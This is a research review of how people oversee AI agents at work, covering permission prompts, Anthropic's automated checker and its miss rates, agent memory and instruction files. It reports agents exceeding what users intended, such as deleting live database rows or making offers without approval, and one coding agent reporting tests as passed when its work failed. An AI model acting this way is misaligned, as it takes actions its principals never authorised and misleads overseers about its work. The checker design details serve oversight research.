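A permission prompt, unlike a pull request, interrupts someone in the middle of a task, and the next one may arrive seconds later. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

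Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure alone is weak evidence, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97 of them. The contrast with plans is also weak evidence, because people may reject a plan to change part of it, and a plan has more parts to object to than a single command.

People's own accounts are more direct evidence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Nearly half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that with constant prompts, "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

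In the same survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider permissions on the computer. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also varied how carefully they checked according to the stakes and the time they had. But some seemed, from their accounts, to have stopped paying attention without noticing, so surveys probably understate inattention.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to take much more care with approval prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The share among other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70%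 against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents.

Even a person who reads every prompt may not learn enough from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show the script's contents. Software that reads the script before allowing the command has an advantage over even an attentive person.

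### The test with planted commands

The best-known evidence for automated checkers comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they responded to prompts.

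Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated checker, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same.

The decline fits habituation, but habituation explains only a small part of the result, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared, since they were working in an environment built for the study and had no project or data of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably do better, but would need to catch six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the checker.

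These testers would also have added little as a second check. The checker missed 116 dangerous commands, and people stopped only six of them. If both had reviewed every command, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that a checker is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

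Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the checker blocked in the experiment, which matters because a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work. In May and June 2026, it had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated checker. But users chose which way to work, and Anthropic's guide, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so the manual sessions may have been riskier to begin with.

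Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. All the data in the article come from Claude Code, so they don't show how well the checker handles an agent that sends email or updates customer records. Even for software, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

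### How the checker decides

Anthropic's engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the checker. Ordinary code first lets through actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, where the user can easily undo the change. A second AI model reviews the rest before the agent carries them out.

That model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because it might be persuaded to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive what the agent found when it opened a file or searched a database. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the checking model should block the cancellation, because the user never named that job and it might belong to a colleague.

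The review has two steps. The first quickly gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Anything it flags goes to a slower second step, which reasons about the case before deciding and reduces false alarms to 0.4% of harmless actions.

The second step also lets more real mistakes through. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The full process missed 17% of them, or about nine, compared with 6.6% for the first step alone. With so small a sample, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Employees had refused some of these actions when they happened, so people working on their own projects do catch some overreach, but this sample can't show what share they catch.

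In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite part of the project's history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Office requests are at least as vague. If a manager tells an agent to "sort out" a customer's complaint, a checker would have to decide whether that covers a £600 refund.

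In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the checker stopped the agent when it tried to grant full control of the cloud account. A blocked agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. Often it finds an acceptable alternative or asks the user. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking a person. If nobody is there to ask, the agent stops.

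A company can also require a person's approval for particular tools, even when the automated checker is on. With a similar system, a finance team could let an agent post routine invoices but require an analyst to approve any change to a supplier's bank details.

### Whether people use the attention they save

Handing routine checks to software is supposed to make people more careful with the few decisions that reach them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the tasks required.

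One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. The first group blocked 60% of those seven, and the second blocked 54%. Fewer prompts didn't make people more selective, and the second group approved the other 46% even though the software had been right to stop them.

A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and by the end of the day had blocked only 40% of all excessive actions.

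The experiment may make the idea look worse than it is. Participants spent only about two minutes making decisions, so those with 18 prompts had little time to get tired. Some approvals were also reasonable. Most of the second group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, although 43% also let it read private messages. The prompts described each action the same way for every group. A prompt that explained why the software had stopped the action might have made people more careful.

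People may also rely heavily on the agent for the larger decisions that this view reserves for them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use an AI agent to study data and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four points in the analysis had two defensible choices, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time. When they explained their decisions afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

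Both choices were sound, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in any single case. But a company that keeps an analyst for these decisions presumably wants the analyst's judgement, and in this experiment a coin flip settled most of the decisions. Analysts could write down their own choice before reading the agent's, though the experiment didn't test this precaution.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests several ways to keep people alert. A company can plant known errors, as the finance manager did with the 20 faulty invoices. It can move people between tasks or have them do some of the work without AI. It can also bar people from approving work they stand to gain from, which would rule out an analyst with a daily target for cleared invoices. Yu and colleagues would have a second person check a sample whenever one reviewer approves a long run of changes. These measures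 take staff time, so a company would have to spend some of what the software saves on checking the people who remain.

### What software can't judge

Dangerous commands are a fairly small part of what people correct. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An agent can do the wrong work without exceeding its permissions, and Salerno and colleagues similarly distinguish between what an agent is allowed to do and what its user intended.

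The sales agent that left out £41,000 of refunds did nothing that a checker of this kind would block. It read a database it had permission to read and saved a draft as instructed. Other software could have caught the error by comparing the total with the finance department's figure, but only if somebody had thought to set up that comparison. Similarly, a check on the Scottish accounts would have used the old boundaries too unless somebody had updated it.

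An automated checker is poorly placed to catch a mistake in the request itself. It compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for, so it will allow an agent to carry out a bad idea faithfully. For example, it can confirm that an analyst asked for a sales report every Monday, but somebody has to ask the regional managers whether they still need one.

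## The view that teams with agents need rules of their own

An automated checker would probably have let Team Agent post the link to the unfinished poster, because the team had no rule against it. Teams rarely need such a rule for people, because someone who embarrassed a colleague this way would feel bad and ask first next time. Qadri and colleagues argue that ordinary teamwork depends on motives like these, so a team that includes an agent without them needs new rules.

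### Neither a tool nor a teammate

In their view, Team Agent was more than a tool because it started actions, judged documents and gave people tasks by tagging them in bug reports. But "teammate" suggests someone who can feel shame and form bonds with colleagues. They would instead treat such an agent as a "new non-human organizational actor", which can act within the organisation but has no experiences, no stake in its relationships and no feel for unwritten rules.

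Trust and accountability would then need another basis. Qadri and colleagues suggest that evidence of reliability might replace personal trust, and a clear chain of people who can check and control the agent might replace social pressure. For example, when a colleague promises to stop tagging the vice-president in bug reports, the team believes them partly because breaking the promise would be embarrassing. If an agent made the same promise, the team would want to see the saved instruction and check the next few reports.

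One objection is that a new category could blur responsibility. A person clearly answers for a tool, and calling an agent an actor gives a manager something else to blame. Wiles and her colleagues had the same worry about the word "employee". The reply is that the new category gives the agent no responsibility. Qadri and colleagues reject "teammate" partly because it makes accountability unclear, and they want organisations to state which people are responsible.

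Some experiments support this reply. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to imagine a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as unfairly rejecting loan applicants. Nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined being the human member themselves.

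So working alongside an AI doesn't automatically free people from blame. But the experiments compared an AI teammate with a human one, not with a tool, and nobody in them had a real job at risk. People may also blame whoever was closest to the failure. A loan officer might take the blame for a system they had no power to change, which is a reason to decide who is responsible before something goes wrong.

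What a company calls its agent probably matters less than the rules it sets. It could adopt nearly everything Qadri and colleagues propose and still call the agent a tool.

### Permissions, marks and undoing mistakes

Qadri and colleagues want workplace software to give agents separate permissions instead of the same kind of access a colleague gets. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which an agent may take an action only if the person it acts for is allowed to take it and both the agent's own role and the circumstances permit it.

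This could help when one copy of an agent serves several chats. If someone in a channel of 1,500 people asked about hiring, the agent could not use notes from the team leads' channel, because that person cannot read them. But it would not have protected the poster, since the whole team could open that folder. The team would have needed a narrower permission, such as letting the agent read drafts but share them only with the owner's agreement. The design also depends on the agent acting for a particular person, but Team Agent often acted unprompted.

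Somebody has to set these limits, and current products don't make that easy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between approving many actions themselves and relying on an automatic reviewer they can barely inspect or control.

Visible marks on an agent's actions would address a different failure. Colleagues saw Team Agent respond to a request for help and assumed that someone was dealing with it. A mark could show that the agent had replied but that no person had taken on the problem.

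Such marks might also make people judge the work unfairly. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*. They had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. Randomly assigned labels showed whether the author was junior or senior and whether they had used AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, but engineers rated the same code lower when it was labelled as a junior author's.

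Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code, so people elsewhere might react differently. Some of the engineers may also have missed the AI label, since only about 12% of the written feedback on labeled code mentioned AI. And the label described a person's use of AI, whereas Qadri and colleagues want to mark what an agent does on its own.

They also want clean ways to undo an agent's work, because staff could not easily find and reverse its edits to a shared document. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to undo an agent's edits to small text files that a person had later changed. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also erased the person's later work. Merging the versions kept that work if the person and the agent had changed separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved if their changes overlapped.

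Restoring a backup can't make people forget something they have read, such as a private remark or an unfinished poster. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use and judged that 203 could do more than read information. They put 115 of those in the least reversible class. These labels are only a draft, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI model, he agreed with about half of them. He usually judged the other tools harder to undo than their labels indicated.

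There is little other evidence on how well recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 dealt with undoing changes and none measured how well an agent's work could be recovered.

### Conduct, responsibility and consent

Staff disagreed about Team Agent's emojis, its comments on their tone and its offers to mediate. One suggested a code of conduct for agents, with company-wide rules and room for each team's own preferences.

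A company would struggle to settle some of these questions for everyone. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* About half of them rated the qualities they wanted in an AI, and they disagreed about whether it should show warmth, take initiative or own outcomes. A company-wide code could still ban private messages about a colleague's tone and leave emojis to each team. It could also cover people, since employees in the study expected colleagues to follow certain manners when passing on work done with AI.

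A stated chain of responsibility would name who sets the agent's instructions, who can stop it and who answers for its mistakes. This would address the complaint that nine people were telling the agent what to do. Defenders of the tool view want much the same from an owner. The law is unlikely to settle these questions soon. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has a liability framework specifically for autonomous agents, and the EU's AI Act doesn't say who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions.

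Qadri and colleagues also want teams, rather than senior management, to decide whether to adopt an agent, so that nobody feels forced to accept it. Yet everyone on these teams had signed a consent agreement before the agent joined, including the participant who felt the company had "thrust" it on the team. People find it hard to refuse something that a manager and eight colleagues want. A trial period followed by a private vote might give them more choice than a consent form does.

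Groups that are free to set their own rules for an agent settle on different ones. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an agent called Liv that joined nine group chats among friends. Each of the six main groups developed its own norms. Some had a formal consent process, while others used the chat to test the agent's weaknesses. Friends can leave a group chat more easily than employees can, so this is only weak evidence of what teams at work might choose.

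Finally, teams could agree on spaces without agents and on tasks that only people should do. Staff had already created private chats to avoid Team Agent, even though they could stop it reading a message, document or bug report by adding the tag "#NoAgent". But the tag works only if people remember to add it every time and trust the agent to obey it. A channel that the agent can't enter avoids both problems.

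### CoworkerBench and the limits of written rules

A code of conduct is useful only if the agent follows it. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents respect the limits of a job. Each agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat, a calendar and a folder of material such as the company handbook. AI models play its colleagues, who have their own goals and authority. The 100 tasks are technically easy, but it is hard for the agent to know what it may decide, promise or share. Another AI model marks the agent against a list of things it had to do or avoid, all of which the agent could have learned from the information available.

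In one task, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. An advertiser's contract in the agent's files requires the sales manager to approve any replacement slot before anyone offers it. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the best of the eleven models tested, handled this correctly on one of three attempts. On the other two, it offered the advertiser a slot without approval. It later tried to withdraw one offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

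At its highest effort setting, Astra 6.2 completed 68% of tasks on a single attempt. It completed 84% at least once in three attempts, but only 50% all three times. If every task had the same 68% chance of success and attempts were independent, it would have completed only about 31% all three times (0.68³). So its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, and repeated trials would help a company find them. A single success is weaker evidence that the agent can do a task reliably, because the agent also failed at least once on two in five of the tasks it completed at least once.

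On average, the models passed 93% of checks on technical work but only 61% of checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. Giving a model more time to reason led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back. More reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for restricting what an agent can send.

The written rules made a large difference to AI reviewers. When Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without showing them the list of checks, four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed days. None objected to the unapproved offers in the advertiser task. With the list, the grading model agreed with two human reviewers' joint verdict on 98% of individual checks. Companies might therefore get more out of a code of conduct by giving it to an automated checker as well as to the agent.

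Professionals also did some of the tasks, often with an AI assistant. The average agent beat them by 26 percentage points on technical checks but scored about the same on discretion. The comparison favours the agents, because the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than normal. Even so, it casts doubt on the claim in Qadri's definition that agents have no social competence. That claim may become outdated sooner than the claim that agents have no stake in their relationships.

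The scores don't measure how often agents would fail in an ordinary office. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, which makes the test harder than everyday work. But simulated colleagues may be more patient than real ones, and the AI marker sometimes passed work that people would have failed. Each test lasted a single day, too short for a team to teach the agent its customs. Barres and colleagues did not compare offices with and without a code of conduct, so they tested how well agents follow rules, not whether the rules improve a team's work.

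### ParallelPilot and supervising several agents

Qadri and colleagues studied many people sharing one agent. Many developers instead run several agents at once and lose track of them. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 people who worked this way and identifies five habits: planning the work, keeping agents from interfering with each other, logging what they do, observing their progress, and deciding which one needs attention.

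Some of these habits resemble ordinary management. One senior engineering manager read agents' progress reports the way they would listen to junior staff in a daily meeting, checking the approach as well as the progress. The researchers built ParallelPilot to support the five habits. It shows which tasks depend on each other, suggests how to divide them among agents, keeps a log, and displays each agent's status on a dashboard. When an agent has a question, its card turns yellow and blinks.

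Sixteen developers then tried ParallelPilot. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with it and another 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it. Half used the tool first.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
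| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Felt that interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The differences in the last two rows were small enough to be due to chance. Developers finished tasks 63% faster and noticed problems more often, but did not feel much more able to fix them. A yellow card can show that an agent is stuck, but not whether a busy agent is doing the right thing. Some developers also felt they understood the work less because the tool kept track of it for them, and one described this as "not thinking as hard."

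The speed-up may not carry over to normal work, because nobody had to review the code or merge it into a larger project. The participants also watched a short video about the five habits before using the tool, which may explain part of the gain. The lesson for Qadri's proposals is that making an agent's actions visible doesn't necessarily give people more control over them.

### Different rules for different roles

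People also need different things from an AI system depending on the role it plays. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management and found three roles:

| Role of the AI | Example | What workers need explanations for | What control means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Flags a possible problem on a scan | Checking the suggestion against their own judgement | Adjusting the help to their expertise |
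| Arbiter | Refuses a loan | Telling the customer why, and what might change the result | Correcting a case where it missed something |
| Manager | Assigns staff to work stations | Questioning who repeatedly gets which work | Challenging the rules and data it uses |

A radiologist wanted the software to warn when a poor-quality scan made its suggestions less reliable. Loan staff needed reasons they could pass on to someone else. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Some staff had seen applicants refused because of bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, but could do little to correct the decision. A crew member at a multinational chain wanted to know why the same colleague was "always, always at the bar", which an explanation of one day's rota wouldn't answer.

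The researchers call the bankers' position an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers are held responsible for decisions the system made. A stated chain of responsibility could make this worse if it named the banker as responsible but gave them no power to change a decision.

An agent can also change roles. C3 AI's invoice agent is an assistant when it drafts a record for an analyst. If it could reject invoices, it would become an arbiter, and the analyst would have to explain the agent's decisions to suppliers. Team Agent acted more like a manager when it tagged people in bug reports. Companies may therefore need to assign responsibility for each kind of action, rather than once for the whole agent.

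These findings come from a small group. Each role the software played also corresponded mainly to one field, so the bankers may have needed explanations for customers because they worked in banking, regardless of the software's role. The findings concern clinical, lending and scheduling software rather than agents that join a team's conversations.

### Which proposals have evidence behind them

Of the proposed rules, undoing an agent's work has the most direct evidence, but only from small, artificial tests. The closest experiment on visible marks studied people's use of AI, and ParallelPilot tested a dashboard together with several other features. CoworkerBench shows that agents often break workplace rules they could have looked up, but it doesn't show whether a code of conduct would help a team. The evidence on consent comes from interviews, which suggest that a signature isn't enough.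 There are designs for separate permissions, but none of these studies measured whether they prevent the mistakes Team Agent made. A stated chain of responsibility and spaces without agents are still only recommendations.

A company introducing an agent to 20 teams could test several of these ideas at little extra cost. It could give ten randomly chosen teams a code of conduct, a named owner and a chat channel that excludes the agent. After three months, it could compare how many of the agent's actions each group had to correct and how many people in each group wanted to keep the agent.

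## Whether corrections last

How long a code of conduct, or anything else staff teach an agent, keeps affecting its work depends on where they store it. The sales analyst could store the instruction to subtract refunds in any of six places.

### Six places to keep one correction

| Place | Who writes it | When it reaches the agent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The analyst | Immediately, until the conversation ends | It vanishes at the end, or a summary leaves it out |
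| Instruction file | The analyst or a colleague | At the start of each task | Other text outweighs it, or it goes out of date |
| Agent memory | Usually the agent | When software loads the note or finds it by searching | The note is wrong, or the search misses it |
| Reusable procedure | A person, or the agent on request | When someone or the agent selects it | Nobody selects it, or it doesn't fit the task |
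| Hook | A programmer, or an agent that writes code | It doesn't need to, because it runs by itself | The code tests the wrong thing |
| Training of the model | The model's developer, or a company that pays for extra training | It is part of the model in every task | It needs many examples and is hard to undo |

A correction in the current conversation usually works straight away. But a model can receive only a limited amount of text, so in a long conversation the software replaces older messages with a summary. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) complained that Claude Code often reversed an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

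Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends adding a line to the instruction file when the agent makes the same mistake twice, or when someone types the same correction as last time. Claude Code loads the main file at the start of a session and again after summarising a conversation. It loads a file in a subfolder only when the agent opens a file there. If the analyst puts the refund rule in the folder for weekly reports, an agent preparing a forecast in another folder may never receive it.

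Claude Code also writes its own notes from users' corrections and loads the first 200 lines of them in every session. Other memory systems search for notes that seem relevant to the request. In two of the studies described below, one such system, Mem0, supplied at most five notes per request, so a note about refunds in the Monday report might be left out when someone asks for a forecast.

Staff can write the steps of a recurring job as a reusable procedure, which Anthropic calls a skill. The analyst could write one for the Monday report, with subtracting refunds as a step. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), the agent starts with only each skill's name and short description, and receives the rest when a person or the agent selects it. A company can therefore keep many skills without filling up the text the agent works from, but the agent may not choose the right skill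 if its description is vague.

Training is the only option that changes the model itself. Some companies pay to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The model can then apply a lesson without a written note, but one remark about refunds is too little to train on. Staff also can't delete a lesson from the model if it turns out to be wrong, and they have to repeat the training when they move to a new model.

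### Why a hook always runs

The model responds to a written refund rule along with the manager's request, the names of the columns in the database and the record of what the agent has already done. A column called "total sales" and a manager who wants a quick answer may lead the model to break the rule. Anthropic describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that a written rule can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or when a file contains malicious instructions.

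A hook works differently because the model can't save a report by itself. The model produces a request to save, and ordinary software carries it out. A hook in that software could compare the report's total with the finance department's figure and block the save if they differ. It would do this even if the model had not applied the refund rule.

The guarantee covers only what the hook tests. This one would catch missing refunds but not a misleading paragraph, and it wouldn't run if the agent emailed the figures instead of saving them. Some of Claude Code's hooks rely on an AI model's verdict, which can be wrong even though the hook always runs.

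Hooks are especially useful for things an agent must not do. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects that had rules about AI-written contributions. Left to themselves, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Reminders or quotations from the policy made three of the four more likely to disclose that AI had done the work. But when a project banned AI contributions, quoting the ban word for word had no effect on three agents and made the other refuse in only 10% of runs. A manager who wants an agent never to email customers should remove its permission to send email as well as telling it not to.

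### OpenAI's data agent

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI built for its own staff. An employee asks a question in ordinary language, and the agent finds the data, writes and runs a database query, and returns an answer or a report. OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets, many of them nearly alike. For example, some tables differ in whether they count people who used a product without logging in.

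The agent can use experts' descriptions of the tables, past queries, company documents and the program code that produces the data. Its memory stores corrections that it would struggle to work out from those sources. In one case, the agent tried to find a particular experiment's records by loosely matching its name, but the correct filter was an exact piece of text in the experiment's settings. Once its memory held that text, the agent could filter correctly. Notes work best for corrections like this, which are short, exact and almost impossible to guess.

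When an employee corrects OpenAI's agent, it offers to save the lesson, either for that employee or for everyone. People can also write and edit memories by hand. The agent displays a message such as "Saved to global memory", whereas the person who told Team Agent to respond less often didn't know where that request went. Xu and colleagues don't say whether anyone checks a lesson before everyone receives it, or how often saved lessons are wrong.

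OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with two screenshots of the agent working on the same question about daily users. Without memory, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory, it finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds. OpenAI chose this one question, and the screenshots don't show whether the answer was right, so they don't measure how much time memory usually saves.

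OpenAI also found that highly prescriptive instructions made results worse. Many questions looked alike but differed in their details, and rigid steps led the agent to take the wrong approach. Tang, who runs the team that built the agent, told VentureBeat that the agent also did better with a small amount of accurate background than with everything the team could supply. But some instructions about method helped. The agent tended to choose a table too quickly, and the team got better results by telling it to compare more tables first.

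OpenAI gives no figures for these findings, but they suggest that a lesson should define terms rather than list steps. "Sales means orders minus refunds issued that week" applies to a weekly report, a forecast or a chart. A list of which tables to open and which columns to subtract may fail if someone asks a slightly different question. Recurring jobs are an exception, and OpenAI packages those, including weekly business reports, as reusable instructions.

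The team checks for any decline in quality with a fixed set of questions about important measures. For each question, a person has written a database query that gives the right result. Software puts the question to the agent, runs the agent's query, and compares the query and its result with the stored versions. A grading model gives a score, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. The tests run continuously during development, so the team can see when a change breaks something that used to work.

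These tests resemble the 300 accepted invoices a finance team could rerun after a model update. They miss mistakes on questions nobody included, and somebody has to update the stored answers whenever the company changes how it counts something.

Tang told VentureBeat that this agent runs on the standard GPT-5.2. OpenAI trains its own models, but it hasn't trained a special one for this agent and found it practical to keep these lessons as text.

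### Whether agents follow what staff write down

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested one simple rule in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code. The agent had to start every function (a self-contained block of code) with a particular comment. It never did this without the rule, but with most versions of the instruction file containing the rule, the main model tested complied for 60% to 68% of functions.

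Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect, and neither did moving the rule or adding a second file that contradicted it. Anthropic advises keeping files under 200 lines because longer ones weaken compliance, but this experiment doesn't support that. The result may not apply to a file full of demanding rules, since the experiment tested one simple rule surrounded by other material.

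Compliance depended much more on the task, ranging from 45% when the agent reorganised an existing menu to 84% when it built a button. Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions, and the first lapse typically came at the fourth. McMillan noticed this decline only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test. If it holds in other work, an agent writing a report is more likely to break a rule about refunds on the ninth region than on the first.

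A new model may also follow staff's old notes better or worse than the previous one did. With the same file, compliance was 68% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, 55% for Opus 4.6 and 82% for Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.7 ran on a newer version of the software.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, compared several ways of storing real corrections. They went through about two months of one person's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent had gone against something the person wanted. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 points to check, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files, and ran them on six models:

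| What the agent received | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about past corrections | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules in writing | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules in writing | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules plus explicit checks on the work | 70.1% |

Showing agents only the relevant rules didn't help, so having too many rules can't have been the main problem in this test. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then didn't follow it. Checking the work helped more than any way of selecting rules, but agents still missed 30% of the preferences. The test covered only one person's preferences, and other people's may be easier or harder to follow.

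### Whether instruction files improve the work

An agent can follow a rule without doing better work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files, and another 300 from popular projects that had no such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and files written by AI models lowered it slightly, but both differences could be due to chance. The AI-written files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%.

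The files did affect how the agents worked. The agents used one software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains the cost. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that people should use the files for unusual requirements and leave out general descriptions of the project.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex went from 59% to 57%. The experiment was small and had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. When agents narrowly failed, the cause was usually a poor design choice or a coding mistake rather than the lack of a fact that the file could have supplied.

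A warning in one project's file that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes did seem to help. Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt with the file and 3.7 times without it. Only a few tasks showed this, but it fits the experience at OpenAI, where a note was most useful when it gave the agent a fact it would otherwise learn from its own mistakes.

A file can also make an agent's work worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page file that turned out to contain two conflicting rules. One was to do exactly what the task asked, and the other was to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which the tasks hadn't asked for. Three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex added the safeguard, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported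 that the work was complete and its own tests had passed, although the work failed more than half of Dhuri's tests.

The size of the fall depends on Dhuri's decision that the task should take priority, and the 11 steps came from only four small projects. Still, the conflict was harmful here because it changed what the software did. The same kind of conflict did no detectable harm in McMillan's test, where the rule concerned a comment.

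All of these tests concern code, where an agent can often find what it needs in the project itself. An agent reading a sales database can't tell that managers expect refunds to be subtracted unless somebody has written it down. Notes may therefore help more with office work, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Whether feedback improves later tasks

Researchers have also built tests in which an agent receives feedback on some tasks and then attempts others. *MemoryBench* (2025) found that existing memory systems were still far from using such feedback well. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) reported better results. It had models write lessons to files after each of three related tasks. After two rounds of feedback, these models scored at least as well as models that criticised and revised their own drafts every time, though each model was tested on only 15 tasks.

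*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested an agent on 185 tasks it had previously got wrong. With stored lessons, the share it got right on all three later attempts rose from 9.7% to 18.9%. Even with the lessons, the agent failed at least once on about four tasks in five.

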